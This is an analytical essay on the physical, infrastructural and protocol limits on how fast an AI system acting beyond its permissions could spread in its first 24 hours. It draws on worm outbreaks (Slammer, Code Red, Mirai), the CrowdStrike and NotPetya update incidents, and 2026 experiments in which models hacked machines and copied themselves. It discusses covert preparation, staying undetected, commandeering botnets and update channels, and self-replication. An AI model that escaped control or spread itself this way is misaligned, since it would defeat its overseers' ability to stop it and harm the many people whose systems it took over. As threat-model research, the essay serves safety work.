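# Physical, infrastructural and protocol limits on how far an AI system could act in the world on its first day

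## What a first day means and what could limit it

An AI system is a program, so it can act on the world only through things that already exist: computers that can run it, cables that carry its messages, accounts that hold money, and machines or people that take instructions over a network. If it tried to act beyond the computers its operators gave it, the speed and scale of its effects would depend partly on its abilities and partly on these things. Writers on AI disagree about how much these outside things matter, and their estimates of how long the system's actions would take differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

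Some expect a sufficiently capable system to change the world within hours or days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* argues that a takeover by an artificial superintelligence (ASI) "can be extremely quick", because engineering, military action and construction could go much faster than humans manage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed that AI research itself could pass from clearly below human level to clearly above it in days or hours.

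Others expect such a system to need months, years or longer because the outside world would slow it down. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay that replies to Bostrom, calls his timescale absurd because scientific and engineering projects do not move that fast. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects both a transformation in "seconds or days" and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He thinks a major project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

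*What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, argues that self-improvement would be laborious because somebody must make computing hardware and plug it in before anything can run on it. A commenter replied that the post had shown that limits exist but not where they lie, so it had not ruled out even a takeoff of one second. The commenter thought one second unlikely, but the objection is fair, and answering it requires measured times and sizes.

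### The terms, and when the clock starts

The *first day* is the 24 hours after an AI system with outside connections first acts beyond the machines and permissions that its operators gave it. Its *reach* at a given moment is the set of machines, accounts, devices and people that it can cause to do something. *Starting reach* is the reach it has when the day begins, for example through its users and connected tools. *Impact* is the change in the world that results from using reach. An AI system's impact can be much larger or smaller than its reach suggests. A program that sits idle on a million computers has large reach and almost no impact, while one message to the controls of one dam could flood a valley.

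A *host* is a computer that runs a program, here often an AI model. The model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained system, stored in a file that must be present wherever the model runs. A model can reach a device without running on it. For example, it may be able to switch off a thermostat that could never hold its weights. An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a goal. A *protocol* is an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages between machines or institutions, such as browsers and websites, or banks that send each other payment orders. A *bottleneck* is the step that sets the pace of a whole process because the other steps must wait for it.

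The start of the 24 hours is open to dispute, partly because a system may have prepared earlier. MIRI expects an ASI to act covertly until it is confident of success, and Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines it gathering resources, knowledge and influence for years or decades before any openly hostile move. The strike itself might then take an hour, but timing it alone would leave out the slow steps that made it possible. The definition above starts the clock at the system's first act outside its permissions, whether or not anybody notices. If the system secretly acquired a server ten years before the strike, hour zero would move back ten years. However, a system could also prepare a good deal without exceeding its permissions, by learning its users' networks during ordinary work or by winning their trust. That preparation has to count as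 starting reach.

The other reason is deployment. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes runs as millions of instances, each with internet access and able to order materials and give directions to people. MIRI expects people to hand more and more control of infrastructure to AI in the coming years anyway. A system in that position has little need to spread, so its first-day impact depends on what its existing connections let it do. An estimate of that impact is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what starting reach it assumes.

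### Laws of nature, infrastructure, and rules

Three kinds of limits apply on a first day: laws of nature, existing infrastructure, and rules and standards. Laws of nature apply everywhere and to everyone. Existing infrastructure is the cables, chips, power supplies, laboratories and factories already in place. People can build more, but very little within a day. Rules and standards are the protocols, file formats, opening hours, approval steps and laws that determine which messages a machine or an institution accepts and when it acts on them. A rule can change overnight, but usually someone other than the AI system has to decide to change it.

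The delay in fetching a web page shows all three kinds of limit. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2015) used 186 computers to fetch the home pages of 28,000 popular websites and compared each fetch time with the time light in a vacuum would need for the round trip along the shortest path over the Earth's surface. The median fetch took 35.4 times as long.

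Physics explains little of that. Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) notes, which gives a factor of 1.5. A ping, the smallest possible message and its echo, took 3.2 times the light-speed minimum in the median, so infrastructure roughly doubles the delay again, mainly through cables that make detours and traffic that does not take the shortest cable. Most of the remainder comes from protocols, with some time for the server to prepare its answer. Looking up the site's address took 7.4 times the minimum, the greeting that opens a connection 3.4, the request and the start of the reply 6.6, and the transfer of the page 10.2, because the transfer protocol begins with a small batch of data and waits for confirmation before it sends more. (These medians add up to 27.6 and not to 35.4, since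 a minority of very slow cases pulls the totals up.)

The figures are old and leave out encrypted pages, so the exact multiple will have changed, although *cISP* (2018), a proposal for a faster network, still cites a typical multiple of 37. The categories also overlap. *Dissecting Latency* traces part of the detour to internet providers' preference for cheaper routes, which is a commercial rule as much as a fact about cables.

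These delays would do little to limit a system on its first day. Half the Earth's circumference is about 20,000 kilometers, and a signal in fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it reaches the far side of the planet in about 0.1 seconds. At the median ping multiple, a message and its reply between opposite points would take a little over 0.4 seconds, so a system could complete about 200,000 such exchanges in sequence in 24 hours. Even at the full multiple of 35.4, which probably exaggerates the delay over such a long path, it could fetch about 18,000 pages in sequence, and many more in parallel.

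The energy cost of computation is even further from binding. Landauer's principle, a result of thermodynamics, sets the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times higher. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use the limit to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule. They assume that each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Present chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves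 room for improvement by a factor of about three million.

Conventional chips will probably never come near that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a remaining gain of about 200 times, based on the energy needed to charge a chip's wires and switch its transistors reliably. Whether the possible gain is 200 times or three million makes no difference on a first day, because engineers would first have to design, manufacture and install the better chips. The number of chips already running and the power available to them set the limit.

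The claim that nature hardly limits an AI on its first day has one important exception, which is work that depends on slow physical processes. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists two limits besides the speed of light and Landauer's principle: experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough must run in real time, and moving matter takes time and energy. Amodei gives the example of cell cultures, which can need days or weeks with no obvious way to hurry them. These limits immediately affect any plan that requires living cells or construction, while a plan carried out entirely through computers and accounts is limited by infrastructure and rules instead. Amodei also expects many limits to weaken over time as intelligent systems find ways around them, but a single day leaves very little time for that.

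### Growth with a ceiling

The quickest way for a program to extend its reach is usually to copy itself, and a simple model is enough to compare cases. The number of copies after time t is

N(t) = the smaller of N₀ × 2^(t/d) and K

where N₀ is the starting number, d the *doubling time* (the time in which the number of copies doubles) and K the *ceiling* (the largest number possible before the process runs out of suitable hosts, money, equipment or other inputs). The same formula works for accounts or devices.

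In an invented example, an AI system starts with 10 copies, the number doubles every hour, and 5,000 suitable hosts are within reach. There are 80 copies after three hours, 640 after six and 2,560 after eight. The ninth doubling would give 5,120, so growth stops at 5,000 just before the end of the ninth hour, and the remaining 15 hours add nothing. Without the limit on hosts, the same process would give about 168 million copies by the end of the day.

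The number of copies reaches the ceiling after d × log₂(K/N₀). Halving the doubling time to 30 minutes means the copies reach the ceiling after about four and a half hours, but the day still ends with 5,000 copies. At the original doubling time of one hour, doubling the number of suitable hosts delays reaching the ceiling by one hour and doubles the final count. With a doubling time of six hours, the day ends with only 160 copies, far below the ceiling. With these numbers, the first day's outcome depends on K if the doubling time is under about 2.7 hours, and on d if it is longer.

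The sharp corner at K is a simplification. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems tends to follow an S-shaped curve, because frictions build up before growth reaches its limit. A standard S-curve with the same numbers has only about 2,500 copies when the simple model has 5,000, so the simple model overestimates the count around midday. By hour 16 the S-curve is within one percent of the ceiling, and the two models roughly agree.

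The ceiling, K, can also rise. Genewein and colleagues estimate that an operator could run about 20 times more instances of an artificial researcher within hours by giving it priority over other work on existing chips, or within weeks by installing new ones. In the example, this would raise the ceiling to 100,000 copies, which the process would reach after a little over 13 hours. Only reassigning existing chips is fast enough for a first day, and only whoever controls the chips can do it.

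The same formula gives a different result for physical growth. MIRI cites algae, which can double in less than a day, as proof that physics permits fast self-replicating factories. If the doubling time is eight hours, the population grows eightfold on the first day and needs ten days to grow a billionfold. That would be alarmingly fast for a factory, but too slow to matter much in the first 24 hours unless the starting stock is large.

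Copying is seldom the only step. Where each step must wait for the one before, their times add:

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Suppose the agent in the example spends one hour planning, waits six hours for a person at a hosting company to approve an account, and then needs two hours to move its weights to the first ten hosts. Growth begins at hour nine and reaches the ceiling of 5,000 copies at about hour 18. If planning took no time, the agent would reach the ceiling one hour sooner. If the approval took 16 hours because the office was closed for the night, growth would begin at hour 19 and the day would end with 320 copies. The approval is the bottleneck, and a system that thought a hundred times faster would still have to wait for it. Steps that can run side by side take only as long as the longest of them. Where any one of several routes will do, the wait depends on the quickest, so an agent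 with 20 applications at 20 companies would wait only for the first company to answer.

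## The Slammer worm of 2003 and the speed of the open internet

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without any help from people. Almost no other steps delay the copying, so a worm's spread comes close to the pure growth that the formula N(t) describes. Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest worm up to that time when it began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, among computers running Microsoft's database program SQL Server or its desktop edition.

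In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and estimated that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. About three minutes after the start, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million copies per second. The rate never rose further because large parts of the network had no capacity left.

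The number of infected machines is less certain than the number of copies they sent. The researchers monitored blocks of mostly unused internet addresses, where almost every arriving message is a stray, and scaled up what they saw. This works well for total traffic, since Slammer chose its targets at random. But the monitors covered only about one address in 16,000, and a mistake in the worm's random number generator kept many copies of it from ever reaching those addresses. The count of 74,856 machines is therefore a lower bound, and Moore and colleagues think the true number was larger. Their best record of the early minutes also broke off after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, just before the peak, although their other data give similar figures for its height.

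### Why Slammer was faster than Code Red

Slammer was 376 bytes of code, or 404 bytes with addressing information, and fitted into a single message. It used UDP, a protocol that lets a computer send a message without first checking that another computer is there to receive it. An infected machine sent copies to one random address after another without waiting for replies.

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web servers in July 2001, used TCP, a protocol that opens a connection before sending data. For each address, the worm had to request a connection and wait for a reply or a timeout. If a machine replied, the worm could then send its program, which was about ten times as large as Slammer. Code Red made about a hundred attempts at once, but it still spent most of its time waiting. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy observed about 11 attempts per second from each infected machine.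 Slammer averaged about 4,000 per second from each machine in its early phase, and the fastest machine observed made 26,000.

Code Red's spread was *delay-limited*, meaning its pace depended on how long each attempt had to wait, so a faster connection would have helped little. Slammer's spread was *bandwidth-limited*, so its pace depended on how many bytes per second the connection could carry. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 30,000 Slammer-sized messages each second, and a program twice as large would have spread about half as fast.

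The protocol only partly explains why Slammer spread faster than Code Red. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm using TCP could also avoid most of the waiting, though it would take more work to program. The delay a protocol causes therefore depends partly on how skilfully a program uses it, and a capable AI system might remove some of the delays that slowed Code Red.

Code Red's population doubled about every 37 minutes, and the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a preliminary report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), gives Slammer's doubling time as 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer was about 260 times as fast as Code Red, but it probably infected fewer machines because fewer ran the software it exploited.

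### Fitting the growth model

Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds needs a small correction. Moore and colleagues estimate that each infected machine initially found about seven new victims per minute, give or take one, so a machine took about 8.5 seconds on average to find one victim. Since every victim began sending copies at once, smooth growth at this rate would double the infected population in about 6 seconds. The 37-minute figure for Code Red seems to follow the same convention. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found a rate of 1.8 victims per hour, which gives 33 minutes by the first method and 23 by the second. The published figures can therefore still be used to compare the two worms and are accurate enough for a rough fit.

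A third outbreak, Mirai, appeared in August 2016 and took over routers, cameras and video recorders. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives its early doubling time as 76 minutes, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours. The table applies the growth formula to all three outbreaks, starting each from a single machine.

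| Worm | Doubling time | Machines | Doublings needed | Time by the formula | Time observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 75,000 | 16.2 | 2 min 18 s | about 10 minutes to pass 90% |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 359,000 | 18.5 | 11 h 23 min | just under 14 hours |
| Mirai (2016) | 76 minutes | 65,000 | 16.0 | 20 h 15 min | 20 hours |

Mirai was still far below its maximum size after 20 hours, so its doubling time determined how far it spread on its first day. It later settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices.

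Code Red took longer than the formula allows because it began to run out of targets. As more machines carried the worm, more of its attempts hit machines that already had it. Staniford and colleagues describe this with an S-curve:

da/dt = r × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and r is the number of vulnerable machines each infected machine finds per unit of time at the start. The factor (1 − a) is the chance that a vulnerable machine, once found, is still uninfected. With a doubling time of 37 minutes, the curve reaches 90 percent after about 13 hours and 20 minutes, close to the observed time. Code Red had nearly finished spreading when a built-in instruction stopped it at midnight.

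On the same S-curve, Slammer would have reached 90 percent of vulnerable machines after 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Running out of targets would therefore have delayed it by only about half a minute compared with the simple formula, and most of the remaining delay came from congestion. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending the early average of 4,000 copies per second, they would have sent 300 million per second. The network carried 55 million, less than a fifth of that. A newly infected machine often shared a full connection with machines that already had the worm, so it added little to the total, and growth stopped being exponential.

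Congestion slowed Slammer, but the worm still reached nearly every machine it could infect, some minutes later than it would have on an uncongested network. A delay of minutes hardly matters over an AI system's first day.

For a worm that guesses addresses, the doubling time and the ceiling also depend on each other. The number of victims that one machine finds per second is roughly

r = s × V / 2³²

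where s is the number of addresses it tries per second, V the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) the number of possible addresses in the format that Slammer used. Halving V halves the ceiling and also doubles the doubling time. With s at 4,000 and r at seven per minute, V comes out at about 125,000. Both inputs are rough, but this supports the view that the count of 74,856 was too low.

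A program's rarity protects it less than the formula might suggest. Moore and colleagues calculate that even if only 20,000 machines were vulnerable, a worm as fast as Slammer could infect them in under an hour.

### How people responded

Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites had set their equipment to discard the worm's messages. Conditions for filtering were close to ideal because the messages were easy to recognize and used a channel that few important services needed. But even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine, so they reduced the congestion without limiting the spread.

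The disruption lasted longer. APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), a retrospective from the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes many hours of network trouble, which ended only as filters became common and operators disconnected infected machines. Many large networks had enough spare capacity to cope, but they kept forwarding the worm's traffic, which made things worse for the smaller networks behind them.

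Repairing machines takes even longer. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that Code Red used more than three weeks before the main outbreak of 19 July 2001, yet hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked it. When the worm became active again on 1 August, each infected machine found only about 0.7 victims per hour, down from 1.8. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the intervening 11 days. A count by Moore and colleagues suggests a smaller share. They found about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of 1 August, a drop of less than a quarter from the July total. Neither method is exact, but both indicate that a great many machines were still vulnerable after a week and a half of intense publicity.

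Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but it contributed to canceled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington. Most of this harm came from congestion, as infected machines filled their site's internet connection and cut off every other computer there, or overloaded the equipment that directs network traffic.

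Slammer could have done more damage, or gone undetected for longer, while infecting the same number of machines. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analyzed the worm, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center release that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Moore and colleagues estimate that if Slammer had stopped sending copies after 10 minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. An AI system trying to keep its access to infected machines would have good reason to avoid the congestion that revealed Slammer.

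### Which conditions still hold

Slammer spread quickly because the program was tiny. The outbreak was large because many machines that anyone on the internet could contact directly had the same unpatched flaw. The worm did not need powerful hosts. Some of these conditions have changed more than others since 2003.

Slammer has almost disappeared. *Take Back Wednesday?* (Ullrich, 2016) reports that about 50 addresses a day still sent Slammer-type traffic, down from 20,000 to 30,000 a day in 2003 and 2004. This is good evidence that old flaws eventually go away, but we can infer little from it about how many machines share a newer one. Direct exposure to the internet was unusually common in 2003. Brent Ozar's *The 20th Anniversary of the SQL Slammer Worm* recalls that many database servers were on the open internet without a firewall, and that many administrators had not installed a six-month-old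 fix because they thought individual fixes were unnecessary. The newer address format, IPv6, also has far too many addresses for a worm to find targets by random guessing, although the old format is still widely used alongside it.

Other conditions have changed less. Few networks blocked the port that Slammer used before the worm arrived, and according to APNIC, many operators still refuse to filter traffic by default because they see their job as delivering it. It is also still common for large numbers of machines to run the same software, which the destructive program NotPetya exploited in 2017. Mirai infected cheap devices whose makers had provided few ways to fix them, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000. These figures are too old and too specific to particular flaws to show how many machines a new worm could infect in 2026, but they suggest that a ceiling in the hundreds of thousands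 would not be surprising.

Network capacity is also a weaker limit than it was for Slammer. *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006) discusses an earlier estimate that a worm like Slammer could infect 95 percent of a million machines in about half a second, only a few times as long as a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth. The estimate assumes that the worm spreads through machines with fast connections and starts with a complete list of its targets, which somebody would have to compile beforehand.

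A program the size of an AI model could not spread at any of these speeds. If a model's weights took up 100 gigabytes, sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, whereas sending one copy of Slammer took about 32 millionths of a second. The receiving computer would also need enough memory and processing power to run the model, which rules out nearly all of the cameras and routers that Mirai used. A model could still get in through identical, unpatched software, but the slow transfer would lengthen the time it took for the number of copies to double, and the shortage of suitable computers would reduce the maximum number of copies.

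However, an AI system could extend its reach without copying its weights. Mirai's devices ran a small program that received commands from a central server, and together they had enough bandwidth to overwhelm some well-defended websites. A model running on only a few computers could likewise direct small programs on many weak machines. Its reach could then grow as fast as a worm spreads, even if copying the model took many hours.

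## The CrowdStrike update of 2024 and software installed on millions of machines

Slammer had to search for vulnerable computers, but a company that sends software updates already has a connection to every computer that runs its product. On Friday, 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, crashing about 8.5 million of them. The crashes were accidental, but they are a good measure of how fast one organization can change millions of machines that already accept its updates.

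### What CrowdStrike sent

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that monitors each protected computer for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program and, between releases, by sending small files that describe suspicious behavior.

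CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the February 2024 version of the sensor. A new type of pattern had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern the company tested or sent accepted any value in the 21st field. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. An automatic check had passed the update because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values.

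CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only Windows machines that had a recent version of the sensor and were online in that period received the file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

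That is an average of about 109,000 machines per minute, more than the 75,000 or so that Slammer is known to have infected altogether. The file did not have to spread from one machine to the next, because customers had installed the sensor long before, given it deep access to their systems and let it accept pattern files automatically. The doubling time in the growth formula therefore does not apply. The count rose as fast as machines downloaded the file, up to a ceiling K equal to the number of suitable machines online.

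CrowdStrike's main advantage over a worm was that it needed no flaw to deliver its file. At Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a worm could in theory spread from one machine to 8.5 million in a little over three minutes, if the network could carry the traffic. But it would need 8.5 million reachable machines with the same exploitable flaw.

### Why the repair took days

Withdrawing the file helped only the machines that had not yet received it. The sensor starts early when a computer boots, so an affected machine could crash again before it downloaded a fix. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that somebody needed direct access to each computer to repair it.

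How fast systems recovered therefore depended on how many people were available to fix them. OPB's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024) reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At a guessed 15 minutes each, the work would take 10,000 person-hours, or 50 hours for 200 people working without breaks.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. More than 97 percent of sensors were back online nearly six days after the faulty release, and about 99 percent after nearly eleven, according to the company's comparison with the number online the week before. That number normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so 99 percent is close to full recovery.

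Those percentages don't cover the first day, for which the best measurements come from hospitals. Tully and colleagues, who were already scanning hospitals' internet services for signs of ransomware, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. About 58 percent of the services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, and about 8 percent were out for more than 48 hours.

CrowdStrike dismissed the study as "junk science" because the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows and Falcon, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. This makes the result for any single hospital less certain, but it can hardly explain the overall result, since one of the two scans recorded an average of about six failures a day before the outage and 128 on the day of the outage.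 The study may understate recovery times, though, because a hospital might well restore its internet-facing servers before the computers on its wards.

Some businesses could not resume normal operations after their machines were running again. Claims Journal's *Delta Rejects CrowdStrike Criticism, Sees $500M Hit From Cyber Outage* (2024) reports that disruption eased the next day at other major US airlines, while Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. The outage had badly disrupted the system that matches Delta's crews to flights. Delta's chief executive said the airline relied more heavily on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than its competitors did.

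The main loss estimate comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release issued only five days after the outage by a firm that insures companies against outages. It covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and attributes about $860 million of the total to six airlines. Delta's figure of $500 million makes the airline share look plausible. The full loss was probably larger, since the estimate omits smaller companies and the rest of the world. Insurers expected to pay for only a small part. Fortune (2024) gives estimates of insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube.

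### NotPetya, an attack through an update channel

Seven years earlier, on 27 June 2017, attackers deliberately used the update service of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread destructive software later known as NotPetya to companies in Ukraine. The British and US governments blamed the Russian military. Microsoft (2017) traced some of the infections to the M.E.Doc updater at around 10:30 GMT. It counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that encountered NotPetya, and then saw infections in 64 other countries. Auchard and Volz (2017), in *New computer virus spreads from Ukraine to disrupt world business*, reported that by the next day it had disrupted ports from Mumbai to Los Angeles and stopped work at a chocolate factory in Australia.

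NotPetya could also copy itself, so it needed the update channel only to get into a company's network. It then spread through internal networks, and an infected office in Ukraine could expose a parent company on another continent. Even so, most victims were where M.E.Doc had its customers. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports fewer than 20,000 infected machines, more than 70 percent of them in Ukraine.

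In ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*, Microsoft security chief Bret Arsenault recalls a 4:13 a.m. alert about an infected device in Ukraine. He says his team had seconds to decide and disconnected the whole country from the company's network. If he meant the time at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, the alert came about 43 minutes after the M.E.Doc activity that Microsoft recorded.

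The damage from NotPetya was very large for so few machines. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). An early estimate by the risk-modeling firm Cyence put the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, an outbreak the month before, at $8 billion. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* gives $10 billion for NotPetya alone. Much of the harm fell on companies that the program had not infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that disruption spread from the firms directly hit to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more.

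NotPetya cost ten billion dollars across 20,000 machines, or $500,000 per machine, compared with about $640 for the CrowdStrike outage. Both ratios are crude, because Microsoft could count only the machines it had data on and Parametrix looked only at large US companies. But even if NotPetya had hit ten times as many machines as Microsoft counted, it would have cost $50,000 per machine. The main reason for the gap is probably that NotPetya made files permanently unreadable, whereas the machines that crashed because of CrowdStrike's file kept their data and worked again after they were repaired.

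### Uniform software and control of the channel

A faulty or hostile update can affect only the machines that run the software, so the number of those machines limits its reach. CrowdStrike's share of the world's computers was small. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that it had 15 percent of the security software market. But its customers were concentrated in particular industries, and the software within an industry can be highly uniform even when the world's software as a whole is not. Parametrix found that the outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500 and about three quarters of the health and banking companies, while Cyber Daily gives 5 percent for manufacturers.

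Using a variety of software limits how many machines a single update can reach. If airlines divided their computers evenly among four security products, one bad file could crash at most a quarter of them. An attacker who wanted to reach them all would need access to all four update channels.

Using a variety of products helps less within one organization. Suppose an airline runs check-in, crew planning and baggage handling on three different products and cannot fly without all three. A mistake by any of the three suppliers would ground its planes, whereas with a single product it would depend on only one supplier. Mixing products makes the worst industry-wide failure less severe, but it can make smaller failures more common for each company.

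An outsider lacks authority over the update channel. The internet can easily carry a small file to 8.5 million machines, but these machines would accept and act on the file only if it came from CrowdStrike. An AI system without that authority would have to obtain it or find another route, which could take minutes or much longer, or might never succeed. The M.E.Doc case suggests that the channel need not belong to a large company, since an attack through a regional accounting program disrupted ports on several continents.

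### What staged release changes

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The pattern files did not go through these stages because the company wanted to respond quickly to new threats and regarded the files as configuration data.

After the outage, CrowdStrike extended staged release to the pattern files. The company first tries a new file on a small group of machines, then sends it to successively larger groups. At each step it waits while it collects data, and it can reverse the change. Customers can also choose where and when to accept these files.

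As a hypothetical example, if CrowdStrike had sent the file to one percent of the 8.5 million machines first and waited an hour before sending it to the next group, it would probably have noticed the crashes and stopped at 85,000 machines. Releasing updates in stages also delays protection against new attacks. With five groups an hour apart, the last group would receive an update four hours after the first.

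Staged release catches only faults that appear while the early groups are testing. The mismatch between 20 and 21 values passed through the sensor's staged release in February, and nobody noticed it until July. A harmful change that stayed inactive for a week could pass the same way. The waiting periods don't stop someone who controls the release system and can skip them. An AI system with less access would lose hours of its first day waiting, and each wait would give people another chance to notice.

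### The starting reach of an AI service

A widely used AI service also connects to millions of people and machines. If a service had a billion weekly users, and each opened it only once a week at a random time, about 7.7 million would open it in any 78 minutes, nearly as many as the machines that CrowdStrike's file crashed. If all the users shared the same model, a change in its behavior could reach all of them without any copying, so the system would begin its first day with a large reach.

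For most users, though, the connection carries only text, images or sound. In an ordinary chat, the model cannot run programs on the user's computer or contact people who have not opened the service. A person has to read, believe and act on whatever the model suggests, which may take minutes or days and often will not happen.

Agents have a more direct connection, because customers give them tools to run commands, change files, send messages or buy things. If one percent of the billion users had connected an agent that could run commands on a computer, the AI system could act on 10 million machines within seconds or minutes, more than the CrowdStrike outage affected. But its access would vary much more between machines than Falcon's does. One customer might let the agent only read a calendar, another might require approval for every command, and few would give it Falcon's level of kernel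 access. The number of connected agents is therefore a poor guide to the system's reach unless their permissions are also known.

The company that runs the service also controls the channel, which the model normally does not. The company decides which model answers, what standing instructions it receives and which tools are available. A model working in one customer's session cannot ordinarily see or direct the copies in other sessions. Copies with the same weights could still behave alike without communicating, just as millions of sensors failed in the same way. But they would need some way to communicate to carry out a plan in which different copies do different things in a fixed order.

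Stopping an AI service can also be easier than repairing the CrowdStrike machines. The provider can switch off the model on its own servers, which stops the chats and agents that depend on it without anybody visiting a customer's computer. But this does not recall messages or restore deleted files, and it may not stop programs that an agent has already started elsewhere. Somebody also has to notice the problem first. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw a file that was crashing millions of computers, but quiet misuse of many customers' permissions could easily go unnoticed for more than a day.

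## The 2026 experiments in which AI models copied themselves to other machines

An AI model is much larger than the Slammer worm, and far fewer computers can run it. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested how AI models could spread under these conditions. When they timed a single new copy, it took between half an hour and about six days.

Earlier experiments tested the steps of self-replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining computers, taking model weights, installing them on new machines and keeping them running. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models managed many of the steps and were improving fast.

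### What the researchers tested

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs by the security laboratory Palisade Research. The researchers told an agent to take control of a second computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which a model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts, but the researchers in that experiment had given it access to the second machine.

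Palisade's larger open-weight model (one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download) was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It has 122 billion parameters and ran on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. It refused the task in 77 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47 (19 percent). Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion parameters, ran on a single A100, an older chip, and succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33 percent). With so few runs, the smaller model's higher success rate could be due to chance.

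Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, succeeding in 29 of 36 runs (81 percent). But it had no access to its own weights, which Anthropic does not release, so it installed the larger Qwen model instead.

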